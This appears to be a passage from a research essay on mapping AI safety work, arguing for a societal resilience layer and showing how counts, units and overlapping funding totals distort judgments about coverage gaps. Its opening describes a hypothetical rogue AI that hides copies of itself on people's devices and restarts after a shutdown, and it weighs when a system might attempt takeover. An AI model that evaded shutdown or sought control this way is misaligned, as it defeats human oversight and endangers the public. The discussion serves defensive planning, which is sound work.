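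A shutdown may not eliminate a rogue AI system. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden parts of itself on people's phones and computers, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the restrictions are lifted. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three extreme responses: a worldwide internet shutdown, specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer considers a complete internet shutdown especially difficult. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

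Gruetzemacher adds that good preparation might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. This assumes that the system weighs its chances and would lose little by waiting. He notes that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take large risks, and better defences might do little to deter it.

Some measures that promote resilience could make this danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor support competition, including open releases of models, and wide access to AI for defenders. They concede that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, although they doubt one is coming. They expect early-warning systems, defences against known risks and better AI literacy to help whether or not one arrives.

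The table shows how much the six kinds of work might help in each situation. The entries are rough judgments based on how each measure works.

| | Limited incident | Slow loss of influence | Superhuman adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity systems | Help people trace an agent and cut it off | Could show how much AI agents do | Weak unless the adversary can't steal or forge credentials |
| AI that finds software flaws | Closes many ways in | Little effect | Removes easy routes, but may miss others |
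| DNA synthesis screening | Can block a dangerous order | None | Closes one route to a weapon |
| Indoor air cleaning | Slows an outbreak | None | Weakens one kind of weapon |
| Media literacy | Helps against crude deception | Might help people keep their own judgment | Probably little |
| Unemployment insurance | Helps people who lose work | Replaces income but not influence | None |

The objection is therefore largely right about superhuman adversaries but mostly wrong about limited incidents. Even where it is right, it is a poor reason to leave resilience work off a map, because mapmakers list some alignment methods that may also stop working on systems more capable than their supervisors. A map is more useful if it shows which threats each kind of work addresses.

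### Ways to draw the border

The simplest compromise is to include only the technical part of the outer layer. This is easy to explain, but it separates measures that depend on each other. If the map includes DNA screening software but not laws about screening, a funder might pay to improve the software when the bigger problem is that many sellers don't use any.

Mapmakers could instead show the outer layer as a border, naming topics such as outbreak detection and linking each one to a good review from the field that studies it. This respects other fields' expertise and takes far less work than listing their projects. But it doesn't help with topics that don't belong to an established field, such as measuring how much influence people are losing to AI.

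Mapmakers could also tag every project with its aim, its methods, what it changes, who does it and whether AI makes the work different. Readers could then apply whichever test they preferred. But giving five tags to each of the roughly 800 links in a review the size of Arb Research's would require about 4,000 judgments, many of them debatable.

Combining the first two would probably work best for most readers. The map would give full entries to technical research that AI has changed or made necessary, such as agent identity, AI that finds software flaws, and methods for detecting disguised DNA sequences. Everything else would go at the border, including air cleaning, media literacy and unemployment insurance. Ordinary DNA screening would also go there, with a link to biosecurity and another on the laws that require screening. Research on measuring gradual disempowerment would get a full entry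 because there is no other field to link to.

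## How including the layer changes judgments about coverage gaps

Funders and researchers will probably look first at the emptiest parts of any map of AI safety research. Adding a societal resilience and adaptation layer changes which parts look empty, even if the work being done stays the same. Defining "empty" also becomes more important, because most people who protect society from fraud or disease have never thought of themselves as working on AI safety.

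### Four meanings of "gap"

Someone who says there is a gap may mean that nobody works on a topic, that AI safety researchers don't work on it, that people do too little for the size of the risk, or that nobody has shown the existing work helps. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | DNA screening as an example |
|---|---|---|
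| Nobody works on it | A search of every relevant field | False, since some sellers already screen orders |
| AI safety researchers don't work on it | A search of AI safety papers and grants | Partly true, since biosecurity specialists do most of the work |
| People do too little for the size of the risk | Estimates of the risk and of what more work would prevent | Plausible in countries that don't require screening |
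| Nobody has shown that the work helps | Trials, or good records of results | Partly true, since a refused buyer may find another seller |

The strongest claim about a coverage gap, "nobody works on it", is also the easiest to refute, because a single project disproves it. "AI safety researchers don't work on it" is a claim about one community, and it matters mainly if that community has something to add, such as knowledge of what next year's models will be able to do. Otherwise, funding may do more good if it goes to the specialists who already work on the problem.

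A busy field can still do too little. Cybersecurity is a large industry, yet in November 2026 nearly nine in ten of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no patch. If the problem is weak evidence, more of the same work won't solve it. A funder who doesn't know whether media literacy lessons help should probably pay for a trial before funding lessons in ten more schools.

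### One map, three counts

The map below is invented. It covers four risks and three layers at which a developer can act. A "yes" means that at least one project works on that risk at that layer. The last two columns show two ways to fill in a societal layer.

| Risk | Testing | Training | Monitoring after release | Society: self-described AI safety projects | Society: all cybersecurity and public health |
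|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks on power grids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineered pandemics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemical attacks | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Without the societal layer, 9 of the 12 cells (75%) have work in them. Adding the layer creates four more cells. If the mapmaker counts only projects that describe themselves as AI safety, one of the four has work in it, a tool for patching power companies' software, and the total is 10 of 16 (62.5%).

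If the mapmaker counts all work in cybersecurity and public health, every societal cell is filled. Email providers filter phishing, power companies employ security staff, and health agencies watch for outbreaks and treat poisoning victims. This brings the total to 13 of 16 cells filled, or about 81%.

All three counts describe the same world, but a funder might conclude from the 62.5% alone that society is badly neglected, or from the 81% alone that the societal layer has no gaps.

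The 75% is the share of developer-side cells with any work in them. The 62.5% is the share of cells in the larger map with any work when only self-described AI safety projects count in the new layer, and the 81% is the share when anyone's work counts. None of these percentages shows whether the work is sufficient, because a cell counts as filled whether it contains one student's thesis or the work of a national health service.

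The choice of rows and columns also affects the totals. If the map covered gradual disempowerment instead of chemical attacks, that row's societal cell would be empty even under the broad count, because neither cybersecurity nor public health addresses that risk. With the same number of developer-side cells filled, the broad total would be 12 of 16, or 75%. Splitting the societal layer into avoidance, defence and remedy would create 12 new cells instead of four. If the patching tool still filled only one, the narrow total would fall to 10 of 24, or about 42%.

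Relabelling can also change the result. If a team that has worked on outbreak detection for years adds "AI safety" to its next grant application, the narrow count rises from 10 to 11 even though the team's work hasn't changed. Mapmakers can have a larger effect by moving a topic between categories, as some have done with user monitoring. Suppose the monitoring column includes both filters on a model's answers and checks on suspicious customers, and the next edition moves the customer checks to the societal layer. The filters still fill the monitoring cells, and the checks now fill the societal cells for phishing and pandemics, so coverage rises from 62.5% to 75%. A reader comparing the two editions might think researchers had responded to the gap.

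### Papers, researchers and money

Counting filled cells ignores how much work each one contains. Counting the work itself requires a unit, and the choice of unit can reverse the result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a map contained only interpretability research and a programme that tests wastewater for signs of outbreaks.

| Unit | Interpretability | Outbreak detection | Outbreak detection's share |
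|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| Researchers | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Money | $5 million | $15 million | 75% |

The interpretability researchers publish often and need little besides computers. The outbreak team spends most of its money collecting and testing samples, and has few new results to publish if the system is working normally.

Two real counts differ about as sharply on alignment. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers (39%), was on enhancing human feedback, which means finding better ways to use people's judgments when training a model. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) instead counted mitigations, which are actions that make a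 risk less likely or less harmful. It collected 831 from 13 documents and put only nine, about 1%, under model alignment.

So alignment looks well covered in one count and barely covered in the other. The categories don't match exactly, and companies may publish research on things that no policy document recommends. But the unit of counting probably explains much of the difference, because someone drafting guidance can cover alignment in a line or two and then list a dozen separate kinds of audit. Testing and auditing accounted for 127 of the 831 mitigations. Two of the 13 documents, from the American standards agency NIST and a British government department, supplied 373 mitigations, or 45% of the total, so their drafters' habits may have strongly affected the counts.

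Saeri and colleagues warn that the number of times a mitigation appears doesn't necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it. They leave open whether the rare ones are neglected or just seldom mentioned.

Counting papers is probably the worst way to measure coverage of the societal layer. A bank that starts delaying large transfers reduces the expected harm from phishing, and so does a water utility that installs its patches a month sooner, but neither is likely to write a paper about it. The number of researchers is a better guide to where expertise is scarce. Spending can be used to compare research with equipment, but expensive work then looks well covered even if it achieves little.

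### What published counts could have found

A low number is evidence of a gap only if the search covered the relevant kind of work. Delaney and colleagues limited their study to research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They excluded systemic safety, although they described it as potentially valuable. Their results therefore can't show whether the three companies work on protecting hospitals or power grids.

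Even for topics within their scope, a count of zero papers may not mean that the companies did no work. They found no papers on multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from interactions between AI systems, but said this understated the companies' work. DeepMind had a game theory team and had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation. The sample missed this work because, for example, a paper's first author worked elsewhere or its title lacked the right keywords. The search also couldn't find research that companies keep private.

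The count included no papers on control, which aims to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned, because the idea was so new that the researchers knew of only one paper anywhere that used the term this way. The British government's AI Security Institute has since made control one of four priority areas for a research fund, so a count that ended in July 2024 is a poor guide to what is missing now.

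Besides counting papers, Delaney and colleagues asked whether companies had a reason to do each kind of research: whether it would improve their reputation, help them deal with regulation or make their products more useful. They expected three topics with few or no papers to remain unattractive to companies. These were multi-agent safety, safety by design (such as mathematical proofs that a system will behave in certain ways) and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise flawed to study them).

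Applying this method to the societal layer doesn't require a new count. A company that sells AI for cybersecurity has a commercial reason to help a utility patch its software but much less reason to pay for stockpiling vaccines, so a gap in vaccine stockpiles is less likely to close without public or charitable money.

Saeri and colleagues faced a different limit. Their definition of a mitigation is broad enough to include a vaccine stockpile or a bank's hold on a transfer. But they searched only frameworks for managing AI risk, which, as they acknowledge, paid less attention to what regulators, purchasers, users or affected communities could do. They also left out measures specific to one sector. Their sample would therefore exclude a bank's fraud manual, even if it greatly reduced the harm from AI-written emails.

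Two of their 23 subcategories come close to societal work. Societal impact assessment has 28 mitigations, but it covers studying AI's effects on jobs, politics and culture rather than reducing them. Incident response and recovery has 30, mainly for the organisation whose AI system fails. An older survey, *AI safety* (2020), divided the field into technical safety, ethics and policy, and wastewater testing doesn't clearly fit any of these.

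Maps that start from AI incidents include more of society's responses. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, each represented by one news article. They used a language model to extract what people did in response, and could classify the responses in 6,893 entries. They started with the categories from Saeri and colleagues, but courts, regulators and customers repeatedly responded in ways that didn't fit. In one case the paper discusses, a US federal court fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

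Popchanovska and colleagues therefore added nine subcategories, most of them for restrictions, legal action, financial remedies and denial. These accounted for 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the database. That range is not the societal layer's share, because the subcategories also cover companies that switch off a faulty feature, which changes their own product, and companies that deny responsibility, which doesn't protect anyone. According to the paper, denial can prolong harm by keeping information from regulators and the public.

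News reports also leave out much of the work at both ends of the causal path. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that companies usually don't publish details of how they retrained a model or changed their monitoring. Outside the companies, a successful defence often goes unreported because it prevents the incident, as when a spam filter blocks an email. A count based on incidents will therefore tend to include lawsuits and compensation but miss the filters and staff warnings that worked.

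The researchers recorded the responses that articles reported, including promised ones, and left their effectiveness to later studies. A filled category in this count therefore doesn't show that a response worked, or even that it happened.

### Funding totals that overlap

Public figures for resilience funding are hard to add up because they overlap and often include other things. The British government has funded some of this research directly. In May 2024 it offered up to £8.5 million for systemic safety research, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects that reviewers selected from more than 300 applications. Each received up to £200,000, so the total was at most £4 million.

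Some of the projects clearly concern society. One studies how fake content could worsen public disorder after a security incident, and another develops ways to investigate and learn from AI failures. But judging by their titles, at least five mainly study how AI systems behave, and three of these are about AI agents that compete or cooperate. Those three belong to multi-agent safety, the topic on which Delaney and colleagues found no company papers. A mapmaker who sorted grants by the funder's label would put them under society and might make multi-agent safety look empty.

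A later British programme, the institute's Challenge Fund, covers safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, according to Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the total as £5 million. The fund sets no amount aside for each area, so outsiders cannot tell how the money is split among them.

In October 2026, the UK pledged an extra £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute tests AI models before release, so at least part of its money belongs on the developer's side of a map. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide the lab with up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).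 If the government and the companies both include these resources in their totals, anyone adding the totals will count them twice.

The OpenAI Foundation's figures are the largest and the easiest to misread. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience together. Two months later it still hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). In March 2026 it announced a plan to spend at least $1 billion within a year (Fortune, 2026). Bret Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the $1 billion would cover life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes, and that it included early spending from the $25 billion.

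Zaremba later reported more than $130 million in resilience grants, a total that includes AI model safety. The category had also grown by then, because Zaremba had added cybersecurity to Taylor's AI resilience list of young people, biosecurity and model safety.

The $1 billion that OpenAI, the company, committed to cyberdefence in September 2026 is separate from the foundation's $1 billion. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company wants organisations to use its $1 billion within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the sum as credit for OpenAI's own products.

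| Funder and date | Amount | What it covers | Problem with adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, May 2024 | Up to £8.5 million | Systemic safety research | Some projects study AI systems |
| UK AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | £5 million | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience | No division by area |
| UK government, October 2026 | £120 million | The AI Security Institute | Includes testing of AI models |
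| UK government, October 2026 | £100 million | AI Biosecurity Lab | Companies will add their own resources |
| OpenAI Foundation, October 2025 | $25 billion | Health and AI resilience | No division between the two |
| OpenAI Foundation, March 2026 | At least $1 billion | Four programmes, for one year | Partly included in the $25 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | More than $130 million | AI resilience grants | Includes model safety, and overlaps with the two rows above |
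| OpenAI, September 2026 | $1 billion | Cybersecurity tools and support | Credit for its own products |

The four OpenAI figures add up to more than $27 billion, but most of that is a long-term pledge of $25 billion that may go largely to health. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific data alone, nearly as much as the $130 million total that Zaremba gave for resilience. That $130 million is about half of one percent of the pledge, and some of it will pay for research on AI models. It is still the best figure for what the foundation had almost committed to resilience at that point.

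The product credit raises a separate problem because its value can be measured in different ways. Suppose a water utility accepts $100,000 of credit. Serving the utility costs the AI company $30,000, and because the utility has only one technician, it gets help worth $20,000 at market prices. All three figures are accurate, but they measure different things. The $20,000 figure is the most relevant to whether the utility still needs help, though it is also the hardest to measure.

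Developer-side totals overlap in the same way. The Alignment Project is a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, and the UK AI Security Institute lists itself, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic among the backers. Adding the project's total to each backer's own alignment spending would count the same money twice. A fair comparison between layers would require tracing each payment from the original funder to the people who do the work.

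### Climate adaptation's 27 per cent

Even an accurate total for the societal layer wouldn't show how much it should receive. Bernardi and colleagues compare societal adaptation to climate adaptation and cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. They also argue that efforts against the risks of advanced AI concentrate mostly on capability-modifying interventions. A total could show whether adaptation's share of AI safety is below 27%, but not whether it should rise to that level.

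The comparison is a useful reminder that a field can treat adaptation as a normal part of its budget. But 27% is a poor target, partly because it reflects what funders spent rather than an estimate of how much damage each kind of project prevents. People who work on climate adaptation may well think it is too low. The OECD's regular reports cover money from richer countries for poorer ones, so the figure probably isn't a share of all climate spending worldwide.

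Societal measures also differ in cost. A sea wall is expensive, but a rule that a second person must approve large payments costs very little. A small share of the money might be enough if the best societal measures for AI are cheap, but 27% could be far too little if they include new ventilation in every school.

Anyone could also reach the target by changing which spending is counted. Suppose funders spend $300 million a year on model safety and $50 million on projects that describe themselves as societal resilience to AI. The societal share is 14%, but it rises to 94% if a mapmaker also includes $5 billion of ordinary cybersecurity spending. A funder would do better to ask how much harm the next $1 million would prevent in each layer.

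### When one layer makes another less urgent

Adding the societal layer to a map may reveal existing protection. This sometimes makes a developer-side gap less urgent, depending on which attacks each layer misses.

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and two layers of protection, each of which misses 10% of attacks. The first layer lets 100 through. If the second fails independently of the first, it misses 10% of those 100, so 10 attacks succeed, or 1% of the total.

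Now suppose the second layer misses half of the attacks that pass the first, so 50 attacks, or 5%, succeed. Its overall miss rate can still be 10% if it would have missed only 50 of the 900 attacks that the first layer stopped. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases, even though five times as many attacks succeed in the second case.

Protections in the outer layer could plausibly fail together. A well-written email with no suspicious link may get past both a spam filter and a trained employee. A small hospital without a technician may have neither backups nor fast patching, even though these seem like very different protections. Testing the two layers together, on the same attacks and in the same organisations, would reveal such failures.

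The next table shows what happens if the developer halves the first layer's misses, from 100 attacks to 50.

| Second layer | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after | Attacks prevented by the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Independent | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Misses half of what passes the first | 50 | Between 0 and 50 | Between 0 and 50 |

With an independent societal layer in place, the improvement prevents only a tenth as many successful attacks as it would alone. Ignoring that layer would make the developer's gap look ten times as urgent as it is.

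When failures are correlated, the result depends on which attacks the developer learns to stop. Stopping the 50 that get past both layers prevents every successful attack, while stopping the 50 that the second layer would have caught anyway prevents none. A developer who knows what spam filters miss can therefore do far more good than one who works only on improving the overall rate.

Some kinds of work make others more urgent or more useful. Better tools for finding software vulnerabilities increase the need for people who write and install patches, and early detection of an outbreak is more useful if there are masks and medicines to distribute. Filling one cell on a map may therefore be a reason to put more money into related cells.

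For most societal measures, nobody knows how often they miss harms, let alone how often two measures fail together. Until someone tests this, a filled societal cell in the map is a weak reason to cut safety work on models, especially where the harm would be irreversible.

### Reporting gaps with and without the layer

A mapmaker can avoid most of these problems by publishing more than one count and explaining how each was made. The following procedure would work for a single risk or a whole map.

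1. Name the risk, and specify which event counts as the initial harm, so that readers can tell a defence from a remedy.
2. State whether the gap is in all work, in AI safety researchers' work, in the amount of work relative to the risk, or in the evidence that the work helps.
3. List the sources searched and the dates they cover. For every zero, say whether those sources could have included work outside AI companies.
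4. Give three counts: developer-side work alone, the same work plus self-described AI safety projects in society, and then everything relevant from other fields. If that last count is too large a job, link to a review by specialists and mark the cell "not counted" instead of "empty".
5. Use at least two units. For money, record who pays, whether it is cash or credit, the period, and what else the figure includes. Remove amounts that are part of a larger total.
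6. When a new edition moves a topic, recount the previous edition with the new categories.
7. Say what anyone knows about how well the work succeeds and whether it fails in the same cases as other layers.
8. Recommend a next project, and explain why the people already working on the problem aren't likely to do it.

On the invented map, the entry for phishing might read as follows. Two of the three developer-side layers have projects. No self-described AI safety project works on the societal layer, but email providers, banks and police do. A search of AI safety papers and grants from 2024 to 2026, and of one review of phishing research, found no study that repeated the 2021 experiment on employee reporting using emails that an AI system had tailored to each person. The gap is therefore in the evidence, and the next grant should fund that repeat experiment before another spam filter.
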